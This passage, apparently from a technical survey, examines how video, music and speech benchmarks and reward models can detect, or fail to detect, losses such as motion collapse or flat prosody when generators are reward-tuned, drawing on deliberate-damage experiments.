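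The motion score may not carry over to newer kinds of video. The DEVIL paper reports correlations above 0.9 with its own human ratings, but *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-shot videos, found only moderate agreement between the official DEVIL score and its own annotators' ratings. *MSBench* kept the seven components, measured them within each shot so that cuts would not count as motion, and fitted new weights to human ratings of 218 videos.

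Two other lists focus on difficult movement. VideoJAM-bench has 128 prompts, and MotionBench, which DenseDPO used, has 419. With five videos per prompt, as in VBench, comparing a base model with its tuned version would take 640 judgements on VideoJAM-bench and 2,095 on MotionBench.

### Physics and the order of events

The models in the original VBench study usually generated about two seconds of video, which leaves little time for one event to follow another. By 2025, leading models could generate five to ten seconds, and scores on several VBench dimensions were approaching their ceiling. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore added 18 dimensions, most with about 70 prompts, covering human bodies, creativity, control, physics and common sense. One dimension tests nine camera movements, two more than VBench++, an earlier extension of VBench.

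The prompts that test the order of events follow the template "A [subject] is [motion A], then they start [motion B]". A vision-language model lists the actions it detects in the video, and a language model checks whether both actions from the prompt appear in the right order. Success rates for the four video generators tested ranged from 14.8% for Sora to 29.3% for Kling 1.6. Longer prompts, of at least 150 words, tell a story in four or five stages.

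Several lists of prompts test physical plausibility. Those on mechanics, heat and materials describe situations such as floating, melting or mixing colours. Another, called motion rationality, tests whether actions have their expected effects. A video fails if a person bites into food that stays whole, walks without moving forward, or draws a knife through an object that doesn't split. For a prompt about eating a hamburger, the questions include whether the mouth touches it and whether it is smaller afterwards. No model passed the motion rationality test more than 39% of the time.

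Few of these faults would show up in optical flow, since a person walking on the spot still moves a lot. Some physics prompts also can't reveal a loss of motion. One describes a time-lapse of dry ice at −90°C, which is cold enough for it to stay solid. The correct video shows a block that keeps its shape, so a model that generates motionless videos would pass.

Automatic scoring can miss what a prompt was written to test. One prompt describes a dog that starts to the left of a sofa and runs round to the front, but the automatic check has questions only about the dog's first and last positions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a video with two dogs, one in each place, can pass. For changes of colour or size, they include a third question about whether the change happened.

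VBench-2.0 also tests for loss of variety, which image tests often miss. For each of ten prompts, a model generates 20 videos, and an automatic measure compares their style and content. Human annotators compare one model's whole set of 20 with another's.

| Quality | VBench | EvalCrafter | DEVIL | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of motion | dynamic degree | optical flow; match with the prompt | prompts in five grades; range and controllability | no general measure |
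| Smoothness | frame reconstruction | no separate measure | VBench's measure | no separate measure |
| Temporal coherence | subject, background, flicker | differences between frames; faces | VBench's measures | identity, clothing, number of objects |
| Physical plausibility | no separate measure | human ratings of correct motion | naturalness, rated by an AI model | mechanics, heat, materials, motion rationality |
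| Order of events | none | none | none | two actions in order; stories |

No suite covers all five. VBench-2.0 has the widest range of events but no general measure of how much a video moves, so a developer who replaced VBench with it would lose the most direct check for motion collapse. Zheng and colleagues recommend using both.

### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

These suites were designed to compare models from different developers rather than one model before and after reward tuning, and their checks against human judgement reflect this. In both versions of VBench, the correlations show how well the automatic scores reproduce people's ranking of four different models. A measure that can distinguish LaVie from CogVideo may still fail to distinguish LaVie from a tuned version that makes slightly calmer videos.

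Tuning also moves a model towards whatever its reward favours, so its differences from the original are easier to predict than those between two unrelated models. A developer who knows the reward can therefore give more prompts to the qualities at risk. If the reward favours sharp, steady frames, the test needs many prompts from DEVIL's upper grades and relatively few landscapes, with results reported for each grade. Annotators should give an overall preference and also say which video better shows the action in the prompt.

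Some suites remove videos before scoring, which can hide damage caused by tuning. Zheng and colleagues discard videos with very little motion when measuring whether objects keep their shape from different angles, because nearly identical frames match too easily. This is sensible for ranking models, but if tuning made a third of a model's videos static, those videos would be excluded from the score instead of lowering it. The developer should report how many videos this step removes for each version of the model.

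Zheng and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the prompts for three of their four models, because rewriting improved those models' results, and gave Sora the originals. They suspect that rewriting helped the three models with physics and may have reduced their variety. If the tuned model gets rewritten prompts and the base model does not, the comparison measures the rewriting as well as the tuning. Even when both get the same text, a rewritten prompt that spells out each stage of a backflip may hide a weakness that users would see when they type only a few words.

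Finally, the base model has to be able to generate what the prompt describes. HunyuanVideo showed two actions in the right order in 26.6% of cases. If a developer tuned it, the other three-quarters of the videos could show an improvement but not a loss. One solution is to run the base model on a large pool of prompts and give more weight to those on which it usually succeeds. The developer should then generate new videos for the comparison. The base model will have succeeded on some prompts by luck, so reusing those videos would make it look better than it is and exaggerate the harm from tuning.

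## What the music and speech test sets contain

Music and speech prompts have to expose different faults than video prompts do. A tuned music model may leave out the instruments named in the caption or repeat the same few bars for three minutes. A tuned speech model may pronounce every word correctly but in a flat voice.

### MusicCaps and its descriptions of recordings

*MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023) introduced MusicCaps together with the Google model that Cideron and colleagues later tuned. MusicCaps contains 5,521 ten-second clips from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds from YouTube, each paired with an English caption written by one of ten professional musicians. The captions are four sentences long on average, and a separate list for each clip names about eleven features, such as genre, tempo and instruments. The researchers also marked 1,000 clips as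 a subset balanced by genre, which they used for their own listening test.

The musicians described recordings they had heard, whereas users of a generator describe music that does not exist yet. One MusicCaps caption starts "A low sounding male voice is rapping over a fast paced drums" and goes on to mention a reggaeton beat, a bass and something like a guitar. It also mentions poor sound quality and background laughter, which few people who want reggaeton would request. One of the MusicRL test prompts is just "Reggeaton with deep bass and a rapping voice".

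A caption that asks for rough sound can still be useful after reward tuning, because it can reveal that the model no longer produces such sound on request, though few users may care. If the reward favours clean sound, the tuned model may produce a polished track whatever the caption says. A listener who judges only the fit to the caption should rate that track lower, but one who judges overall appeal will probably prefer it.

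In their listening test, Agostinelli and colleagues played raters two clips for each caption and asked which clip the caption described better. They told raters to ignore sound quality, which they measured with an automatic score that compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real music. They then listened to cases in which raters had preferred the real recording to MusicLM's clip. These captions tended to be extremely detailed, to describe the order of events or to contain a negation.

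Agostinelli and colleagues trace MusicLM's trouble with negations to MuLan, the network that links text to music. This matters for tuning because Cideron and colleagues used MuLan to compute their reward for fit to the text. One MusicCaps caption describes a folk song with no percussion. If MuLan misreads the negation, a model tuned on its score could add drums without losing any reward, and only a listener would notice.

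### Longer recordings and other listeners

*The Song Describer Dataset* (Manco, Weck and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,106 captions of 706 recordings, 95% of which last two minutes. Captions can therefore describe changes that a ten-second clip is too short to include, such as a verse leading into a chorus. In one folk song, "later a shaker emerges as the singer uplifts the melody". The writers were 142 volunteers, who did not need musical training. They were asked to write one sentence, so the captions average about 22 words, compared with 55 in MusicCaps. A checked subset of 746 captions follows all the instructions.

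A quarter of the recordings have captions from several people, who noticed different things. One person wrote that a folk song had a warm, cosy sound, a male voice and acoustic guitars. Another recommended it for a slow morning of reading or working. If the first caption is used as a test prompt, listeners can check the generated music for each feature it names, which is harder with the second because it mainly suggests when to play the song.

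Manco and colleagues proposed Song Describer for evaluation only, partly to discourage developers from fitting their models too closely to one collection. They generated music from the MusicCaps and Song Describer captions with two models, Riffusion and AudioLDM, and automatically scored how well the music matched the text. AudioLDM scored higher on MusicCaps, by 0.21 to 0.19, but Riffusion scored higher on Song Describer, by 0.17 to 0.15. The gaps are small and the researchers did not ask people to judge the match, so this is only weak evidence that the choice of captions can change which model wins.

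### What people ask a music generator for

In *From Prompting to Describing*, Park and Arthur (2026) measured how requests for music differ from descriptions of it. They took 200 English prompts that people had typed into Udio, a commercial music generator, and had 70 English-speaking listeners describe the resulting clips. A language model then sorted the words in the prompts and descriptions into seven categories.

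About 95% of the prompts named a genre, compared with 62% of the descriptions. Genre words made up 39% of the text in prompts and 15% in descriptions. About three-quarters of the prompts contained a story, a scene or a lyrical theme, which was less common in descriptions. Listeners wrote more about instruments, mood, tempo and tone. The instructions may have encouraged this by requiring enough detail to tell the clip from a similar one.

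Some parts of a request are much easier to hear than others. Listeners used the word "country" for 74% of the songs whose prompts contained it and "guitar" for 38%, but they rarely used "love" or "upbeat" for songs whose prompts contained those words. Park and Arthur also compared the overall meaning of each prompt with that of the listeners' descriptions. Story or scene words made up 45% of the words in the worst-matching quarter of prompts, compared with 17% in the best-matching quarter.

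A suite made only of captions therefore leaves out much of what people type. Adding story prompts would make the suite more realistic, but listeners would struggle to judge how well the music fits them, because a clip of music cannot show a particular character or journey. For these prompts, asking about overall preference is probably more useful than asking about fit. Park and Arthur chose Udio partly because Suno, another commercial generator, uses a language model to rewrite prompts extensively. When a service rewrites prompts, a developer has to decide, as with video, whether to test the music model alone or the whole service.

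### The 101 prompts behind MusicRL

Cideron and colleagues collected the prompts for their human comparison from within the company, aiming for a balanced range of genres. The list includes Gregorian chant, a violin concerto, reggaeton and industrial techno. The prompts are 3 to 25 words long, and many read like requests. Ten are in the past tense and sound more like captions or lines from a story, such as "The two rappers traded verses over a pulsating synth beat".

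A few of the prompts could expose likely side effects of tuning. One describes a gramophone needle that "crackled and hissed", which conflicts with a reward for clean sound. Another is for an a cappella Christmas song, so any added instruments would be a mistake. About a third call for a singer, a rapper or a choir, but none includes lyrics.

The list is a weaker test of how music changes over time. One prompt describes a metal riff that "builds tension and anticipation", and about a dozen name a part of a song, such as an intro or a chorus, but none calls for a transition from one part to the next. A model that had lost the ability to develop a tune could still do well on nearly all the prompts.

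Raters gave each clip a single score from 1 to 5 that covered fit to the prompt, sound quality and overall appeal, so a gain in one could hide a loss in another. If a tuned model left out the gramophone's crackle but sounded better in other ways, its score might not change. Separate scores for the three qualities would show both the loss and the gain.

### Full songs with lyrics

Many newer generators produce whole songs from lyrics and a description of the style. *YuE* (2025), a paper on an open model of this kind, describes a test with 42 full-length songs from each model. The English prompts specify genre, instruments, emotion, tempo and lyrics. Forty researchers, including seven trained musicians, compared pairs of songs on twelve criteria, such as clear structure, accurate lyrics and tempo control. Because the criteria are separate, a developer can find out, for example, whether tuning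 improved the voice but made the model skip lines.

Long songs make such tests time-consuming. At three and a half minutes per song, a listener needs almost five hours to hear 42 pairs once. MusicRL's 101 pairs of 30-second clips take about an hour and forty minutes.

*Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (2025), which tunes a song generator on preferences, reports an even smaller listening test. The test randomly combines the lyrics of 20 distinctive songs with recordings that serve as audio prompts. Ten professional annotators rate each song on overall quality, vocal melody, harmony between voice and instruments, and accuracy of the lyrics. Because 20 songs per model were too few for checks during training, the researchers added 90 prompts that appear in neither the training set nor the listening test. They made these the same way as the prompts for the preference data, so the two sets differ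 mainly in wording.

Other song sets focus on how good the music sounds. *SongEval* (2025) contains generated songs in nine genres, which experts rated on five aesthetic qualities. *SongBench* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) randomly pairs 4,000 lyrics with 384 style prompts, all written by a language model. Music specialists rated 11,717 songs, most of them generated, on vocals, instruments, melody, structure, arrangement, mixing and overall musicality.

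None of SongBench's seven ratings covers how well a song fits the prompt or how accurate its lyrics are, so a tuned model could improve on all seven by turning every request into well-produced pop. The random pairing may also put sad lyrics with a cheerful style. Both versions of a model would face the same mismatch, but listeners would struggle to judge whether the music suits the words.

SongEval and SongBench also come with programs that predict the experts' ratings. Wu and colleagues tested how often each program picked the song that experts rated higher. Guessing would be right about half the time.

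| Songs compared | SongEval's program | SongBench's program |
|---|---|---|
| One from LeVo, one from Suno | 82% | 86% |
| Both from Suno | 55% | 62% |
| Both from LeVo | 43% | 64% |

Both programs did well when the songs came from different generators and much worse when they came from the same one. As with the video measures, a program that ranks unrelated generators correctly may not help much in comparing a base model with its tuned version.

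### Checking a request item by item

MuRA-Bench is closer to real requests and gives listeners more to check. It comes from *MIRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a music paper unrelated to the image method of the same name. The researchers edited anonymised requests from Mureka, a commercial song generator, into 100 test prompts. A language model drafted a list of requirements for each prompt, and a music expert revised it. Some requirements come directly from the prompt, and others spell out what it implies. For example, if a request refers to an artist, the list describes audible features of the style instead.

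Music Flamingo, a model that answers questions about audio, then judges each requirement with yes or no. From its raw scores for the two answers, $z_i^{\text{yes}}$ and $z_i^{\text{no}}$, the researchers calculate how confident it is that the song meets requirement $i$. This amounts to applying the logistic function $\sigma$, which reward models also use, to the difference between the two scores:

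$$q_i = \sigma\big(z_i^{\text{yes}} - z_i^{\text{no}}\big).$$

A song's score is the average of $q_i$ over all its requirements. The results also appear separately for seven groups of requirements: style, instruments and voice, mood, rhythm, harmony and melody, structure and energy, and production.

The separate results are especially useful after tuning. If the tuned model stops meeting one of a request's 15 requirements, and that requirement's $q_i$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the song's score drops by only about five points out of 100, and small gains on other requirements could hide the loss. Three open song generators scored between 60.5 and 76.5 overall on the original prompts, so the score has room to rise or fall.

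Experts rated 100 clips on individual requirements to check the automatic judgements. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with Music Flamingo's and 0.25 with CLAPScore, an older measure that compares the whole prompt with the whole clip. But the *MIRA* system also uses Music Flamingo to choose its best output, so its high scores on the benchmark are not independent evidence. The researchers therefore added blind expert ratings of 400 clips.

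### Sentences and reference voices

In zero-shot speech tests, the speaker in the reference recording usually says something other than the test sentence, so the model has to infer the delivery. If the speaker also recorded the test sentence, listeners can compare the generated version with a real recording.

ByteDance researchers released Seed-TTS-eval, a widely used speech test set, with the 2024 paper *Seed-TTS*. It has about 1,000 English items from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and about 2,000 Mandarin items from the DiDiSpeech collection. A further list has about 400 hard cases in Mandarin, including tongue twisters and sentences with many repeated words, where speech models may skip or repeat words.

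The standard scoring is automatic. One program measures how closely the voice resembles the reference, and another transcribes the speech. The character error rate (CER) compares the transcript with the intended text:

$$\text{CER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of characters that the recogniser substituted, left out and added, and $N$ is the number of characters in the text. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula with words instead of characters. The CER can exceed 100% because the recogniser can add characters.

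A model tuned on a reward for the two things Seed-TTS-eval scores automatically, like the one in the *AuK Technical Report*, will probably score well even if its delivery has become dull. The hard cases do not solve this problem, because a model can recite a tongue twister perfectly in a monotone. The reference recordings may also make the dullness less obvious, since people often sound rather flat when they read unconnected sentences aloud.

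*EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) has more demanding text. The researchers used language models to expand a small number of human-written prompts into 1,645 test cases. The six categories are questions, emotions, foreign words, complex sentences, difficult pronunciation such as web addresses and formulas, and paralinguistic features such as laughter and sighs. An audio-language model compares two recordings and picks a winner, but a developer could give the same prompts to human listeners. The set does not test how well a model imitates a reference voice.

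Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, built KoCC-TTS, a set of 50 Korean utterances from real call-centre conversations, to judge conversational delivery. Listeners heard two versions of an utterance without knowing which system had produced each, and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow or called it a tie. They could therefore notice one tuned model's monotone speech, which the character error rate did not reflect.

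The set has only 50 utterances, and Shin and colleagues collected only 596 votes from 27 people to compare nine systems. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so each pair received about 17 votes on average, covering at most a third of the utterances. The votes can show a broad preference, but not which kinds of sentence a model handles badly. The results may also not carry over to audiobooks or news, because the base model was trained on 18 hours of call-centre speech.

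### Where flat speech is easiest to hear

A listener can tell "You've already paid." from "You've already paid?" only by the pitch, and the same is true of many statements and questions in everyday polite Korean. A model that flattens its pitch can turn a question into a statement while its CER stays at zero. Flattened pitch is much harder to notice in a sentence such as "The office opens at nine", just as a loss of motion is harder to notice with the lake prompt.

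| Type of text | What flat speech would lose | Set with prompts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | the difference between asking and stating | EmergentTTS-Eval |
| Emphasis | which word carries the contrast | no separate category |
| Emotion | whether the speaker is pleased or annoyed | EmergentTTS-Eval |
| Dialogue | a tone that suits the conversation | KoCC-TTS, as single utterances |
| Long passages | variety from one sentence to the next | none |
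| Rare names | little, as the main risk is pronunciation | none |
| Code-switching (changing language mid-sentence) | some of the rhythm where the languages meet | EmergentTTS-Eval, through foreign words |

The lack of long passages is a serious gap. A rise and fall in pitch that sounds pleasant in one sentence becomes tiresome when all twenty sentences of a story repeat it. Listeners who hear each sentence separately, and in random order, are unlikely to notice the repetition.

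The speech recogniser used for automatic scoring may mistranscribe rare names and foreign words even when the model pronounced them correctly. Tuning on the CER could then push the model towards whatever pronunciation the recogniser transcribes correctly, even if that pronunciation is wrong. A listener who speaks the language is a better judge of these items.

### Gaps in coverage

The table shows which sets have prompts or scores for the main qualities of generated audio. "None" means the set has neither for that quality, and a dash means the quality does not apply.

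| Quality | Music sets | Speech sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to instrument and genre | MusicCaps, Song Describer, MusicRL's 101 prompts, YuE's songs, MuRA-Bench | – |
| Acoustic quality | MusicCaps and Song Describer (automatic), MusicRL's 101 prompts (part of one rating), SongBench, MuRA-Bench | none |
| Musical structure over time | YuE's songs, SongBench, MuRA-Bench | – |
| Vocals and lyrics | YuE's songs and the 20-lyric test (both), SongBench and MuRA-Bench (vocals) | – |
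| Intelligibility | only through the accuracy of lyrics | Seed-TTS-eval, EmergentTTS-Eval, KoCC-TTS |
| Speaker likeness | none | Seed-TTS-eval |
| Prosody | – | EmergentTTS-Eval, KoCC-TTS |
| Pace and pauses | tempo only: YuE's songs, MuRA-Bench | no separate category |
| Proper ending | none | none |

The last row matters because tuning can damage a model's ability to stop. Shin and colleagues found that one of their tuned models often spoke the whole text and then failed to end the recording. The CER rises only if the recogniser transcribes extra words, so it could miss a long hum or silence. Cutting every clip to the same length before the listening test would hide the fault completely. In music, testing for this fault requires full songs, because a 30-second excerpt usually has no ending to judge. For both speech and songs, the developer can report how many outputs reach the length limit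 before and after tuning, and play listeners the remaining clips in full.

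## Controlled damage: what rewards miss and people notice

A suite can contain the right prompt and still fail, because the reward or the human judge may not respond to the fault that the prompt brings out. Researchers can test this by deliberately degrading one quality of a clip, then checking whether the score falls and whether people object. Since they did the damage themselves, they know which version is better.

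### The motion ladder

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, studied models that change an existing video according to a written instruction. If the instruction is to give a walker a red coat, the walker should keep walking. From each edit they made three versions of the same length with more and more of the motion removed. For a clip of eight frames, this "motion ladder" would look like this:

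| Version | Frames shown |
|---|---|
| Original edit | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Hold-2 | 1 1 3 3 5 5 7 7 |
| Hold-4 | 1 1 1 1 5 5 5 5 |
| Frozen | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

Every frame in the damaged versions comes from the original, so individual frames look just as good. The researchers took 120 edits by eight editing models from the VE-Bench collection and built a ladder for each, consisting of the original and three damaged versions. They then counted how often a damaged version got the highest score. Random ranking would put a damaged version first 75% of the time.

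| Score | Damaged version first |
|---|---|
| Composite | 97% |
| Composite without its temporal term | 62% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | 98% |
| VideoReward, text alignment | 22% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% |
| VideoScore | 80% |

The composite adds up measures of how well the edit follows the instruction, preserves the source video and stays consistent over time. The temporal term accounts for most of the higher scores it gives damaged clips. One temporal measure shifts each frame along its estimated motion and calculates how much the result differs from the next frame. The average error fell from 33.2 for the originals to 23.4, 16.1 and 0.03 as the damage increased, because repeated frames are identical.

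VideoReward and VideoScore are reward models trained on human ratings of videos. VideoReward has separate outputs, or heads, for different qualities. Its motion-quality head gave its highest average score to the frozen clips, possibly because clips with large movements had more visible flaws in its training data. Both models' overall scores are close to 75%, so they seem more insensitive to the damage than biased towards it.

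Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model used as a judge, did detect complete freezing. On a scale from 1 to 7, it gave frozen clips an average of 3.71 and the originals 5.29. But it gave hold-2 clips 5.38, so a developer relying on it would have missed the milder damage.

### What people chose

Li, Gao and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of clips with the editing instruction above them, and asked which clip carried out the instruction better. Five people judged each of 100 pairs, giving 500 votes on edits of 30 source videos. The percentages exclude answers of "about the same".

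| Original edit compared with | Pairs | Votes for the original |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-2 | 30 | 96% |
| Hold-4 | 30 | 98% |
| Its first frame, animated with another video's motion | 30 | 100% |
| Another genuine edit, as a control | 10 | 62% |

The control result is consistent with an even split. On the 90 pairs with damaged motion, the composite score matched the majority of raters' choice only 32% of the time and VideoReward's motion-quality head 23%, both worse than guessing.

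These votes are strong evidence that people notice stuttering, but weaker evidence that they notice a smooth loss of motion. In a hold-2 clip, the walker still covers nearly the same distance, but in small jumps, so raters may have objected to the jumps. None of the scored pairs included a frozen clip. The same study also made a version that imitates a calm, tuned model more closely, by slowing the edit fivefold and blending neighbouring frames to keep the movement smooth. The composite ranked the original above this version in only 34% of pairs, and the motion-quality head did so in 11%. The human study did not include this version.

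### Tuning on the same rewards

A flaw in a reward matters most if tuning exploits it. Li, Gao and colleagues tuned two video models, UniVideo and CogVideoX-2b, with direct reward gradients and measured how the amount of motion changed.

| Reward | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Optical-flow reward | −35% | −88% |
| Motion-aware reward | +1% | +9% |

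The UniVideo figures cover only edits that started with real motion. Across all UniVideo edits, the composite reduced motion by 28%. An automatic measure of how well edits followed the instruction improved slightly as motion fell, so a developer tracking only that measure would have seen an improvement.

The same composite reward increased motion in CogVideoX-2b, so a reward that favours damaged clips does not always lead to motion collapse. The samples are small. The CogVideoX-2b test used eight source videos. In UniVideo, the motion-aware reward kept more motion than the composite on every source, and the reported p-value of 0.016 matches a sample of six. People did not judge the tuned models' videos.

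Selecting outputs by reward was safer than tuning on the reward. When the researchers used the rewards to pick the best of several ordinary UniVideo outputs, they saw no comparable loss of motion, probably because none of the candidates resembled the damaged clips. When they adjusted a video's starting noise to raise its composite score, motion fell by 55%. A reward that works for picking good videos from a batch may therefore still be unsafe for tuning.

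The researchers developed the motion-aware reward in the table as a remedy. It takes the differences between successive frames as an extra input and learns from pairs of original and damaged clips. It never ranked a damaged version first on the VE-Bench ladder, partly because it had trained on the same kinds of damage. But it also ranked the original higher in 91% to 100% of pairs with three kinds of damage it had not trained on.

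The training also included clips with random jitter. Without them, the reward scored the original higher than a jittery clip only 53% of the time, so a generator could have raised its score by shaking the picture. An earlier version, which added a separate score for motion that matches the source, increased motion by 52% when the researchers adjusted the starting noise. A prompt such as "a mountain lake at dawn" is useful with rewards like these because it can reveal movement that nobody asked for.

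### Clips in the wrong order

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, tested the effects of reordering events and of holding frames, which leaves events in their original order. They cut each of 1,000 generated videos into six segments and rearranged the segments so that none stayed in place. For another 1,000 videos, they kept only 8 to 12 frames per video and held each frame until the next.

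| Judge | Intact clip over shuffled | Intact clip over held frames |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 93% |
| VideoReward, the best of nine reward models | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 64.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The human figures come from 45 pairs for each kind of damage. Six of the nine reward models scored 50% or lower on the shuffled clips, with ties counted as errors. Showing the models more frames helped a little on clips with held frames, but hardly at all on shuffled ones.

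VideoReward does much better here than on the motion ladder, although both studies used its motion-quality head. A clip reduced to 8 to 12 frames probably stutters more obviously than a hold-2 clip, and the videos came from different models. A reward can therefore pass one test of lost motion and fail another, so developers should test it on damage as mild as they expect from tuning.

For the shuffled clips, Li, He and colleagues used only the 1,000 videos with the most motion, since "Reordering is visible only in a clip that moves". In shuffled videos of still lakes, people might have missed the damage too, which would have narrowed the gap between people and rewards.

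They also found that raters can report damaged motion as poor picture quality. In one set of clips, they regenerated the movement between fixed frames. Raters who were asked about visual quality chose the intact video in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. When raters saw only single frames from the same clips, they never preferred the intact version. A lower rating for picture quality after tuning may therefore reflect a change in motion.

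Damaged clips can also improve a reward. The same researchers trained a reward model on 160,000 pairs covering eight kinds of damage, with no human labels, and used it to tune a video generator. People compared the result with two other tuned generators. It won 55.4% of its comparisons, while a generator tuned on VideoReward won 43.3%. The comparison did not include the base model.

### Choosing among whole videos

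Most rewards have passed a different kind of test, in which people compare complete videos that differ in many ways. In *OnlineVPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used several generators to make eight videos for each of about 100 prompts, and trained annotators picked the best of each eight. They then checked how often each reward model ranked that video first, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance.

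| Reward model | Trained on | Annotators' choice ranked first | Ranked in the top four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | images | 12% | 77% |
| ImageReward | images | 14% | 79% |
| MPS | images | 15% | 79% |
| HPS v2 | images | 25% | 80% |
| VideoScore | videos | 41% | 93% |

A random choice would be among the top four videos half the time. The image models could evidently rule out some of the weaker videos, but three of the models were barely better than chance at picking the best video. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to faults such as flicker, which image models cannot measure.

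VideoScore did far better, but it ranked the versions on the motion ladder little better than chance. Comparing several generators may be easier, because a reward can score well just by favouring the generator that is usually stronger. In benchmarks of human preferences between videos, Li, He and colleagues could predict 74% to 78% of the choices from the names of the two generators alone. That shortcut is much less useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version.

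Longer videos are also harder to judge. In *DenseDPO*, Wu and colleagues checked how often automatic judges agreed with people on one-second segments and on whole five-second videos.

| Judge | 1-second segments | 5-second videos |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 61% | 51% |
| LiFT | 65% | 55% |
| VideoReward | 72% | 60% |
| VisionReward | 72% | 62% |
| GPT o3 | 70% | 53% |

The two columns use different sets of human labels, which may account for part of the drop. But when GPT o3 judged the long videos one second at a time and took a majority vote, its accuracy on the same labels rose from 53% to 71%. In more than 60% of the pairs that people labelled by segment, each video was better at some moments and worse at others, so a single verdict on such a pair can hide a fault that lasts only a second.

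### Music with parts removed

Cideron and colleagues removed information from their reward model instead of damaging the music. The model, trained on users' choices between two clips, correctly predicted 60% of the choices in a separate set. A version trained without the text prompts was about as accurate. Versions given only three to five seconds of each clip reached 56%. Guessing would give 50%, so shortening the clips removed about four of the model's ten points above chance.

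Users were evidently responding to something that a few seconds of audio don't fully capture, such as how the music develops. The reward model could not have been much more accurate in any case. The researchers' own team agreed with the users on only 60% of the 156 pairs they judged.

The result without text is harder to interpret. Users chose the clip that scored higher for fit to the prompt only 51.6% of the time, and Cideron and colleagues conclude that fit was not a main reason for people's preferences. However, both clips came from the same model and prompt, so they may often have fitted the prompt about equally well. Users might still care a great deal if one clip left out a requested violin. The result does suggest that a reward learned from such choices does little to keep a generator following its prompts.

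In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) paired clips with the wrong prompts to test five models that rate music from 1 to 5. The strongest, Qwen3-Omni, lowered its rating for fit to the prompt by 1.57 points, and the other four lowered theirs by at most 0.46. Qwen3-Omni also lowered its rating for musical quality by 1.05 points, although the music was unchanged. A developer who relied on that quality rating could conclude that the music had become worse when only its fit to the prompt had.

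Evidence about damaged structure is thinner. *TuneJury* (2026), which presents a reward model for music, reports a test without human listeners in which playing eight clips backwards lowered their average score from −0.10 to −0.74, about as much as adding moderate noise. The reward is therefore sensitive to reversal, but reversal also turns every drum hit into a swell, so the lower score may reflect strange individual sounds more than the order of phrases.

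*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) describes a more targeted method, in which a music generator works in blocks with limited memory of what came before, which produces abrupt transitions. Clips like these, with captions that ask the music to build or change, would be a useful addition to a listening test.

### Speech with the wrong melody

In Japanese, the pattern of high and low pitch can change a word's meaning. In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026) had a speech generator swap high and low pitch in some phrases. Fifteen native speakers and six programs that predict mean opinion scores (MOS), including UTMOS, rated the naturalness of the resulting speech.

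| Phrases with swapped pitch | Listeners' MOS | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.44 |
| 10–20% | 3.19 | 3.43 |
| 80–90% | 2.16 | 3.47 |

None of the six predictions changed by more than 0.1. This may be partly because the programs had not trained on Japanese speech, though their predictions generally did follow listeners' ratings when the researchers added noise or distortion.

Swapped pitch is wrong rather than flat, so the nearest evidence on flatness comes from the same listeners' ratings of natural recordings by 20 speakers. Speakers with more varied pitch tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.48), while the predictions showed almost no such link. These speakers may also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that flattening a voice would lower its rating. *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation* (2026) also reports slightly lower ratings for flat speech,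 but the weights in its measure of expressiveness were chosen to match human ratings as closely as possible, so some of that link is built in.

In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) damaged English speech in ten ways and had three linguists label the results. To misplace a pause, they added a comma to the text, as in "I dropped my, keys". To make the delivery less natural, they altered the pitch, evened out the loudness and shortened the vowels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the linguists' agreement was 0.73 for misplaced pauses but only 0.46 for expressiveness. Neither mean opinion score (MOS) predictors nor audio-language judges reliably detected the full range of errors.

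If trained linguists often disagree about whether an ordinary sentence sounds lifeless, as the lower agreement on expressiveness suggests, untrained listeners will probably disagree too. A question whose meaning depends on pitch gives listeners something definite to judge.

### Motion against visible flaws

In most of these experiments, people compared the damaged version directly with the intact one. On the motion ladder, both clips have equally good frames, so a viewer who chooses the moving clip doesn't sacrifice frame quality. Reward tuning creates a harder choice, such as the one between the smeared backflip and the flawless clip of the gymnast who stays on the mat. People who reject a stuttering copy of a good clip may still choose the static gymnast, as annotators often do when the livelier clip has visible flaws.

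The ladder therefore shows that people value intact motion, but not how much picture quality they would give up for it. *IsoVRBench* can't measure this either, because most of its damage is designed to change one quality at a time. Researchers could measure the trade-off by pairing a clean, slowed clip with one that has intact motion, then blurring the second clip in steps until half the viewers prefer the slowed one. A speech test could compare a flat but correct reading with a lively one that has a mispronounced word.

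### Using damage to choose prompts

Developers can use the same method to screen prompts before tuning. They generate a video from the base model for each candidate prompt, make a smoothly slowed copy, and ask a few people which version better shows what the prompt describes. If viewers don't notice the difference, or don't mind it, the prompt is unlikely to reveal a loss of motion after tuning. The lake prompt would probably fail this check and the gymnast prompt would pass. The main test should then use new videos.

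The same check works for sound. Listeners can compare a spoken sentence with a copy whose pitch varies less, or hear a music clip and say which of two captions it was made for. If they can't match the clip to its caption, they are unlikely to notice when a tuned model stops following that caption.

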